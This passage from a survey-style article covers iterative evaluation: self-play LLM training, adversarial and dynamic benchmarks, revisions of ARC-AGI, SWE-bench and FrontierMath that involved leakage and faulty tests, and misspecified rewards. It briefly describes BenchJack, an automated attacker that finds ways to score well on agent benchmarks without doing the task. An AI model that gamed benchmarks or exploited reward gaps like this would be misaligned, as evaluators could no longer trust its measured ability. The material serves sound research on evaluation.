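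Warriors from different runs also came to perform more alike against the human opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. This suggests that the starting warrior matters less over time, but the effect was weak and did not appear in every run, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs also used the same language model to write code, which may have contributed to the similarity. Within each run, performance changed less from round to round, but Kumar and colleagues note that this partly results from the method, because each new opponent makes less difference as the history grows.

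Some of the programs exploited the measure in a different way. The researchers had to modify the simulator to handle edge cases such as growth that produced astronomically large numbers. An archive of opponents would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the software that scored the battles.

### Language models that write problems for each other

Developers use a similar loop to train language models. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions and a solver answers them using a search engine. Both start from the same base model and take turns training, without human-written questions or answers. The proposer gets a larger reward for questions that are challenging but still have a verifiable answer. As the solver improves, the reward for simple questions falls, so the proposer moves on to questions that need more steps.

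The solver's training method compares several attempts at the same question, so the solver learns nothing if they are all right or all wrong. With eight independent attempts, this happens 92% of the time when the solver's success rate is 99%, but less than 1% of the time when it is 50%. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) therefore keeps only questions of medium difficulty, much as reduced virulence favours tests that half the solvers fail.

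These systems differ mainly in how they decide what counts as a correct answer:

- R-Zero, an early example from 2025, relies on the model's own answers, so it can train the solver towards the model's mistakes.
- *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver, but limits it to coding tasks and checks the answers by running the code.
- *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* adds a small number of human examples, which guide the proposer and also go into the solver's training.
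- *J-Zero* (2026) includes the judge in the process of self-improvement, which makes it harder to tell whether the solver is improving or the judge is becoming more lenient.

In *Dr. Zero*, the proposer adapts to the current solver, which resembles Core War with K = 1. Cycles are probably less of a danger than in Core War, because a correct answer to a factual question stays correct whatever the proposer does next. But a solver that trains mostly on the latest questions could forget how to answer earlier kinds. Retesting it on questions from every past round would reveal this, though the amount of testing would grow with the number of rounds.

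## Benchmarks extended in rounds with examples that fool the model

In a dynamic benchmark, people write the tests, rather than a computer as in coevolution. They look for questions that the current model gets wrong. Developers use some of these questions to train a better model and keep the rest as a test, and people then repeat the search on the better model. The goal is a model that handles every case of interest, and the measure is its accuracy on the questions collected so far.

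Language researchers took up this method around 2019 because fixed benchmarks were becoming too easy for models. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) noted in *Adversarial NLI* that GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, had quickly needed a harder successor. They wanted a benchmark that could last longer because people could always add another round.

### Adversarial NLI

Their task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers received a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but fooled the model. They saw the model's answer after each attempt and had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. In one example, the passage mentions a journalist's assassination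 and the statement says that another individual "laid waste" to him. The passage implies the statement, but the model chose a different label.

Two other people checked every statement that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The test sets contain only statements that were confirmed to have fooled the model, while the training data also include ones it got right.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
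|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Confirmed failures, as a share of all statements | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed failure | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the failure rate fell again, to 6.9%.

The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test. Guessing would score about 33%.

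| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on the first round kept rising as later data came in, so there is no sign of forgetting here. But a model trained on all the earlier rounds still did poorly on each new one. This is partly because a test made only of statements that fooled RoBERTa is bound to give RoBERTa a low score. BERT scored exactly 0% on the first test for the same reason.

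The choice of which model to fool can also affect which model scores highest. With the same training data, RoBERTa beat XLNet 73.8% to 67.6% on the first test, which workers had written to fool BERT. XLNet was ahead on the two tests written to fool RoBERTa, 50.7% to 48.9% and 48.3% to 44.4%.

Better reading may also explain little of the gains in the later rounds. When Nie and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the statements without the passages, it still scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3. They interpreted these scores as a sign of how hard the tests were, because a model trained only on the new data did well on an older benchmark.

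### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform. It began with four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Across all rounds collected by then, 33% to 44% of examples were confirmed model errors, depending on the task.

The hate speech task provides some evidence from a test that was not part of the rounds. Trained analysts wrote content over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the model after each one. The model improved substantially over that time, and the final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests.

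Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the examples are expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets, and the cost tends to rise as models become harder to fool. Another objection is that scores from different rounds are not comparable. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by having developers upload their models, so that the platform could run old models on new data. *Dynatask* (2022) then made it easier for other researchers to set up their own tasks.

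The most relevant objection is that progress might be cyclical. If annotators, the people who write the examples, concentrate on a model's latest weakness, the next model may repeat errors that earlier rounds had corrected. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all the rounds, perhaps with more weight on recent ones. They expected that the process would then converge, with annotators eventually finding and removing every bias.

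### Three rounds in theory

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examined whether this convergence follows from the procedure. Their model is generous to dynamic benchmarks in several ways:

- Some classifier makes no errors at all on the target distribution, which represents all the cases of interest.
- In every round, developers find a model with an error of at most ε on the current benchmark.
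- Annotators then find every case in the target distribution that this model gets wrong.
- The next benchmark is an equal mixture of the original data and the errors found in each round so far.
- The final product is a majority vote of all the models.

If ε is zero, three rounds are enough to make a majority vote of the three models always correct. Each new model is right on every case that an earlier model got wrong, so no two models are wrong on the same case.

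If ε is positive, two models can share some errors. If the original data match the target distribution, the first model is wrong on at most ε of all cases. The second benchmark is half original data and half errors of the first model. The second model's error is at most ε on the whole benchmark and therefore at most 2ε on either half, so it repeats at most a fraction 2ε of the first model's errors. The two models therefore share errors on at most ε · 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. In the third round, each part makes up a third of the benchmark, so the limit for each part is 3ε.

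| Pair of models | Errors of the earlier model | Share that the later model repeats | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | ε | 2ε | 2ε² |
| First and third | ε | 3ε | 3ε² |
| Second and third | 2ε | 3ε | 6ε² |

A majority vote of three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². At ε = 0.01 this is 0.0011, about a ninth of the single-round bound. When ε is above 1/11, or about 9%, the bound is worse than ε.

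The bound is somewhat loose, because the second model can't have an error rate of 2ε on both halves at once. In the worst case, all its errors are new and the third model repeats as many of them as its error limit allows, which gives 6ε².

If the original data differ from the target, Shirali and colleagues measure the gap by Δ, the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on one distribution and on the other. The bound on the vote's error becomes 11ε² + 8εΔ. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, the vote's error is at most 0.0051, while the first model's error on the target could be as high as 0.06.

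This result requires the vote. After ten rounds of model building, the original data make up only a tenth of the benchmark, so a single model with an error of 0.01 on the whole benchmark could be wrong on 10% of the original data. As with learners in zero-sum games, the guarantee covers a combination of all the rounds, not the last round alone.

### How forgetting limits later rounds

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no number of rounds can guarantee an error below ε²/8. Their proof constructs a sequence of models that satisfy the rules but share a mistake the vote never corrects.

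For ε = 0.1, the construction uses 800 equally likely cases. Each of the first 20 models gets 20 cases wrong: one that every model gets wrong and 19 that no other model does. When the annotators add a model's errors to the benchmark, the shared case is only one of the 20 in that batch, so a later model that misses it has an error of 5% on the batch and 2.5% on the original data. Both are below the 10% limit, so developers have no reason to fix the shared mistake.

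By round 21, the benchmark consists of the original data and 20 batches of errors, each with a weight of 1/21. The developers could now submit a copy of the first model. It fails the whole batch of its own errors, which adds 4.8 percentage points to its error, and it misses the shared case everywhere else, which adds about 4.6 more. The total is 9.4%, still within the limit. Developers can continue to reuse old models forever. Every model gets the shared case wrong, so the vote does too, and the vote's error is 1/800, which equals ε²/8.

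In this example, the benchmark keeps all the old questions, but each batch counts for less as new ones arrive. Once a batch has a small enough weight, a model can fail it completely and still score well. Giving old batches more weight does not solve the problem, because the weights must add up to one, so some batch will always have a small share. A benchmark that reports average accuracy has no rule like the one in de Jong's archive, where a replacement had to pass every test its predecessor had passed.

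This worst-case result proves that meeting the error limit each round does not guarantee progress, although real developers might well fix the shared mistake anyway. Shirali and colleagues conclude that three rounds are optimal, but this holds only up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.01, the upper and lower bounds on the error are 0.0011 and 0.0000125, so their theorems do not rule out later rounds reducing the error by a factor of up to 88.

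Boosting avoids the limit by giving more weight to cases that the models combined so far get wrong. A mistake that every model makes keeps gaining weight until a new model has to correct it. The error after t rounds is at most e^(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2), which approaches zero as t grows. At ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.00007 after 20 rounds. But the organisers would have to calculate a weight for every possible case and draw new examples from the target distribution, which Shirali and colleagues consider impractical.

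### Questions without a right answer

So far, every question has had a correct answer. Shirali and colleagues next suppose that a share δ of cases has random labels, as might happen when annotators disagree. Any model gets about half of these cases wrong, so they are over-represented among its errors.

Suppose 10% of cases have random labels and ε is 0.01. The first model is wrong on 5% of all cases because of random labels and on at most 1% for other reasons. At least five sixths of the errors that annotators find are therefore on unanswerable questions. When these errors become half of the next benchmark, the share of unanswerable questions rises from 10% to at least about 47%. That share can stay high for on the order of δ/ε rounds, and a model's score then depends less and less on the questions that have answers.

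Checking the labels helps with this problem. In Adversarial NLI, people confirmed about 62% of the apparent model errors in the first round, but only 49% in the second and third. This fits the theory's prediction that disputed questions make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. The checks cannot catch everything, because even if everyone chose among the three labels at random, at least two of three checkers would agree with the writer 26% of the time. But an expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable, so checking seems to have kept the problem small there.

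### A nested benchmark

Shirali and colleagues also propose a more complex design that reduces the guaranteed error further. The organisers run the three-round process and treat the vote of its models as a single classifier. Annotators collect this classifier's errors and add them to the data for a second three-round process, then do the same for a third. The final classifier is a majority vote of these three classifiers.

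The first vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of cases. The three models behind the second vote are wrong on at most 2ε, 3ε and 4ε of those cases, so the second vote is wrong on at most 9ε of them. Both votes are therefore wrong on at most 99ε³ of all cases. Adding similar limits for the other two pairs of votes gives a total of 543ε³.

| ε | Three rounds, 11ε² | Nested design, 543ε³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.068 |
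| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.00054 |
| 0.001 | 0.000011 | 0.00000054 |

The nested design has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. It also takes nine rounds of model building instead of three, and each further layer would triple the number. The organisers can't save time by running the three processes in parallel, because different groups of annotators might find the same errors. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the nested design's error is ε³/2, so the second layer cannot be guaranteed to square the error again, to the order of ε⁴.

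### Simulated benchmarks

To find out whether bad sequences occur in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated 100 dynamic benchmarks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 50 on SNLI, an older language inference dataset. They first trained a model on each dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so that a perfect classifier existed. In each round they trained a new model from a random start and gave more weight to the examples it got wrong. They found these errors automatically, without human annotators.

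The vote's error stayed above zero on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 25 rounds, so they can't show whether the error would have reached zero with more rounds. The models were also very small, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters.

The runs on each dataset differed only in their random starts and randomness during training, yet some ended with much lower errors than others. The pattern behind the theoretical bad sequence partly explains this. Shirali and colleagues calculated how far the mistakes shared by early models were also mistakes of the vote. On CIFAR-10, this score after four rounds correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the score after six rounds correlated at 0.68 with the final error. This suggests a form of path dependence, in which the overlap between early mistakes affects the final result.

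Shirali and colleagues also infer from the nearly unchanged spread between runs that good and bad runs stay that way. Their correlations do not support this for the early rounds. On CIFAR-10, the vote's error after four rounds was barely related to its error after 25 (a correlation of 0.18, not statistically significant), so many runs must have changed rank.

### Twenty rounds with human writers

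Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a much longer experiment with people. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten passages and asked whether each statement followed from its passage. Each round took about a day. They compared three ways of collecting training data, with separate workers for each:

- Workers wrote statements without seeing any model.
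- Workers tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- Workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each method produced 550 statements per round, and the researchers kept those with reliable labels. They trained a model on the data up to each round and tested it on about 1,000 statements written by experts. The experts had not tried to fool a model, so the test's design did not favour the adversarial methods.

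Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Accuracy with that data then levelled off and its advantage disappeared, while data from the retrained model kept bringing improvements. As that model improved, workers fooled it less often and wrote more complex sentences. The researchers stopped because accuracy on separate validation data was levelling off by round 20.

The final model trained on data from the retrained-model method reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79% accurate. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value because ordinary data had stopped helping.

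The benefit was smaller for a newer model, ALBERT, which reached 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data from the retrained-model method. On test sets with other passages, models trained with the three methods scored about the same, and none did noticeably better than the model from before the experiment. Twenty rounds therefore improved the model on these ten passages but not at language inference in general.

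### Whether theory and experiment conflict

Shirali and colleagues present their result about three rounds as an explanation of bottlenecks in practice. It is compatible with the study by Wallace and colleagues, in which the advantage appeared only after the fourth round, mainly because the two concern very different levels of error. The best model in that study was still wrong 15.6% of the time. If ε is about that size, the theoretical limit of ε²/8 is 0.3%, far below any error the experiment reached. The upper bound of 11ε² is about 27%, so the theory doesn't guarantee any gain from three rounds either. The earlier gains and the levelling off near round 20 therefore neither refute nor confirm the theory.

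The theory also ignores the amount of data, because it assumes that model developers see the whole distribution in every round. In the experiment, each round added 550 new statements, so part of the later improvement probably came from having more examples. In addition, Wallace and colleagues tested a single model trained on all the data so far, whereas the theory concerns a vote.

Anyone who had stopped this experiment after three rounds would have concluded that ordinary data were better, so the theory should not be read as practical advice to stop there.

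New questions also have a benefit that the theory leaves out. Developers who repeatedly use a fixed test to choose between models can gradually fit their choices to its particular questions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies programs that a language model improves by search, and proves that scores can rise without real improvement even when each comparison gives only one bit of feedback, namely which of two candidates scored better. The margin of error needed to trust a score grows roughly as √(k/N), where k is the total number of bits and N is the number of test questions, so ten times as much feedback requires about ten times as many questions for the same margin. Fresh questions in each round would limit this problem even if they were no harder than the old ones.

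A newer method uses rounds to repair a benchmark's scoring instead of adding questions. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an automated attacker called BenchJack looks for ways to get a high score on tests of AI agents without doing the task. A coding agent then patches each flaw, and BenchJack attacks the new version. When the original benchmark was well designed, three rounds reduced the rate of successful attacks to nearly zero. The process also stops if fixing the remaining flaws would require a redesign. The rate measures only BenchJack's success, so a stronger attacker might still find exploits.

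## Successive versions of AI benchmarks, 2019 to 2026

The three-round guarantee for dynamic benchmarks assumes that the organisers keep the old questions and add new ones. Most well-known AI benchmarks are instead fixed sets of problems, which their makers repair or replace when the scores stop being informative. This usually happens for one or more of three reasons:

- Ability: models have learned to do the tasks, so the best ones all score near the top.
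- Leakage: the problems, their solutions or close copies have entered the training data, so scores rise without a matching rise in ability.
- Faulty items: some problems have wrong answers, or tests that reject correct solutions.

Only leakage is an example of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable as people optimize for it. A benchmark that models have truly mastered has served its purpose, and errors in an answer key exist before anyone trains on it.

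### ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when the winner of the annual competition reached 55.5%.

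ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used harder rules, such as ones where a symbol's meaning depends on its context. That year's competition winner scored 24% under limits on computing resources. A year after its release, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both versions as effectively saturated, largely because of scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model to organise its work.

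There were also signs of leakage. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a model that referred to the number 3 as green while solving a puzzle. ARC does use 3 for green, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The official test puzzles are private, so the model had probably learned the code from public ones. The prize's organisers could not tell whether developers had trained on such data deliberately.

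ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (25 March 2026) describes hundreds of game environments with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A model has to discover the rules and goals by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives overfitting as one reason for the change, because even a carefully made static set becomes vulnerable once developers expand their training data to target it. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

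In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on environments that are not public. The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

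| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the harness alone changes the score by 36 percentage points.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already argued for the other settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now reports both results, using the Standard harness to compare models and the Provider Adapter to test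 what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

Astra's result looks like a real gain in ability. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games.

### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from the history of one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a report of the problem and the code from before the project's fix, and must write its own. It passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests taken from the project.

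Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and some reports left out details that the tests required. OpenAI therefore worked with software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, and three engineers checked each one. OpenAI published the resulting set of 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Eighteen months later, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

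OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. In dynamic benchmarks too, unanswerable questions make up a growing share of the failures as models improve.

OpenAI also found leakage. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the report word for word. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

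Leakage matters most where the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not in the report, and the model's reasoning showed that the name came from the project's release notes. A programmer who had not seen the later version would have had little chance of guessing the name.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic tasks from Scale AI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July.

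Scores on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a new audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

Broken tasks also raised scores. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 passes were on broken ones. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so it probably explains only some of the passes on broken tasks. In the other cases, models may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered it from training.

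Pro also repeated the 2023 choice to take tasks automatically from the history of software projects. Programmers write the tests in such projects to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. This fault appeared in the original benchmark, remained in Verified despite three expert reviews per task, and recurred in Pro. OpenAI now wants purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers.

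### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. The benchmark contains original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and all but twelve are private. Tiers 1 to 3 range in difficulty from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record score of 13% on that tier for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

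By then, Epoch AI had begun to find errors. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one for a grading fault and the other for a fault in the problem statement. On 11 May, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

The second version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

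Faulty benchmark problems can be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated the share of FrontierMath that models could solve with many attempts. By then, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the rest were probably out of reach only because their official answers were wrong.

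In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, presumably 40 of the 41 private problems that remained. GPT-5.4 Pro's earlier 38% came from the version with the errors, so the rise cannot all be due to greater ability.

Epoch had announced a successor on 1 September. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%.

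This design removes two of the three reasons for replacement, at least at first. No solution can leak before someone has found one, and Lean rejects invalid proofs, although the translation of a conjecture into Lean could still contain a mistake. Once a proof by a model or a mathematician is published, it can leak like any other solution.

### The reasons for each revision

The table shows the reasons for seven revisions. A dash means that the organisers did not give that reason, or that there is little evidence for it.

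| Revision | Ability | Leakage | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | main reason | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | main reason | contributed | – |
| SWE-bench to Verified (2024) | – | – | main reason |
| Verified to Pro (2026) | – | main reason | main reason |
| Withdrawal of support for Pro (2026) | – | – | main reason |
| FrontierMath to its second version (2026) | – | – | main reason |
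| FrontierMath Tier 4 to Erdős problems (2026) | main reason | – | – |

Only two of the seven revisions responded to decay under optimization, while four responded at least partly to faults present from the start. Better models also made those faults easier to find, because AI systems did much of the checking for Pro and FrontierMath.

The organisation that judges a benchmark can have a stake in the result. OpenAI decided when to drop both coding benchmarks, which were used to test its own models as well as others. It published its detailed evidence about Verified, including the leakage in its own model, so others can check at least some of the examples.

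### How long benchmarks last

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months if the Provider Adapter score counts. Larger studies also find that many benchmarks saturate quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that models had reached 80% accuracy on 27 of the 52 reasoning benchmarks it examined. Nearly all of the other 25 were recent.

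Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level observed and are too close together to tell apart. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth best scores, divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index was at least 0.7, which they class as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That share was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years.

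This trend was not statistically significant, although age and test size were the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered many factors together. The index itself partly produces the finding on size, because a larger test reduces uncertainty, which raises R. Private tests saturated about as often as public ones, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy does not help prevent saturation.

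The share of saturated benchmarks also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 90% on 500 questions and the fifth best scores 88%, their index is 0.96, or very high saturation. With the full 500 questions, it would be 0.36, or moderate. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category.

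Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, but a month after the study appeared, The Decoder described its first two versions as effectively saturated.

Benchmarks also stop being informative at different times, which makes long comparisons difficult. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and calls the informative ones a "moving battery" because the set keeps changing. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) proposes switching to a new benchmark when the spread of the top five scores on the old one, divided by their spread on the new one, is below 0.2. For example, if the top five scores are within 1 point of each other on the old benchmark and within 10 points on the new one, the ratio is 0.1 and the rule recommends switching. The rule needs only public scores, but it does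 not show whether models have mastered the old benchmark or been exposed to its answers.

### Whether revised benchmarks measure ability better

If revisions converge on the goal, the gap between a benchmark's scores and an independent test of the same ability should shrink from one version to the next. A drop in scores when a new version appears is not enough to measure that gap because, as *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* notes, the new tasks may be harder or leakage may have inflated the old scores.

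A cleaner test compares problems of the same kind that differ only in whether the developer could have seen them. FrontierMath allows something close to this, because OpenAI has access to only part of it. For the first version, Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two parts:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
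| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The lower tiers show the gap that leakage would produce, but Tier 4 shows a larger gap in the opposite direction, and neither gap is statistically significant. The comparison covers one model on one version, so it does not show whether the gap is changing. Repeating it on the corrected version would help, though with so few problems only a large gap would be detectable.

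The audits provide no evidence that revision improved the coding benchmark. At least 16% of the tasks in Verified were faulty, compared with 27% to 34% in Pro. These figures are not fully comparable because OpenAI checked only the Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, so the true share of faulty tasks in Verified may be higher.

ARC Prize, which organises the ARC-AGI benchmark, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra's score of 99.9% on the third version leaves almost no room for improvement, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. For the next version, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

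## Reward functions corrected between rounds of optimization

Developers often train an AI system to maximise a numerical reward, which serves as the measure of its performance. If the reward leaves out part of what they want, training can make the system worse in ways that do not show up in its score. Developers can correct the reward and train again, but the same problem can recur if the corrected reward still leaves something out.

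### A reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Leaving resources in the omitted attributes earns no reward, so if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

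This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the designer's utility ends below any given level, however low, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

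Without the first condition, some incomplete rewards do not have this effect. The condition usually holds when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources put into it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the condition holds under mild further assumptions.

Suppose an AI system divides 24 hours of television a day between news, drama and sport, and each doubling of the hours for one type is worth one point to the designer:

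value = log₂(news) + log₂(drama) + log₂(sport)

The best schedule has 8 hours each of news, drama and sport, and is worth 9 points. The current one has 2 hours of news, 10 of drama and 12 of sport, and is worth 7.91. If the reward counts only news, optimizing it raises the schedule's value at first. The value is down to 4.46 by the time news takes up 22 hours and drama and sport have one hour each, and it falls without limit as drama or sport approaches zero.

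### Updating the reward in time

In the second part of the model, the designer reviews the whole state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, she can keep the reward, replace it or switch the optimizer off. Without further assumptions, the most she can guarantee is that nothing gets worse, and only by switching the optimizer off immediately. Otherwise, it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the optimizer is efficient, meaning it takes resources from omitted attributes only to raise included ones.

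The designer can then guarantee an improvement by including the attributes that are currently most sensitive, because resources move from where they are worth less to where they are worth more. This works only near the current state, since sensitivities change as resources move. Reviews must therefore be frequent enough that the optimizer, even at top speed, cannot move beyond the range of the guarantee between them.

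In the television example, suppose that the reward can include at most two of the three types. Two updates might go as follows:

| Stage | Types in the reward | News | Drama | Sport | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 10 | 12 | 7.91 |
| First reward | news | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8.91 |
| First update | news, sport | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8.92 |
| Second update | news | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9.00 |

Under the first reward, the designer can safely let the optimizer move four hours, because the value would rise to 8.75 even if all four came from drama. After the first update, four hours would be too many, because the optimizer could move them all from drama to sport and lower the value from 8.91 to 8.75. The designer therefore steps in after one hour. As the schedule approaches the best one, the sensitivities get closer together and she has to review more often.

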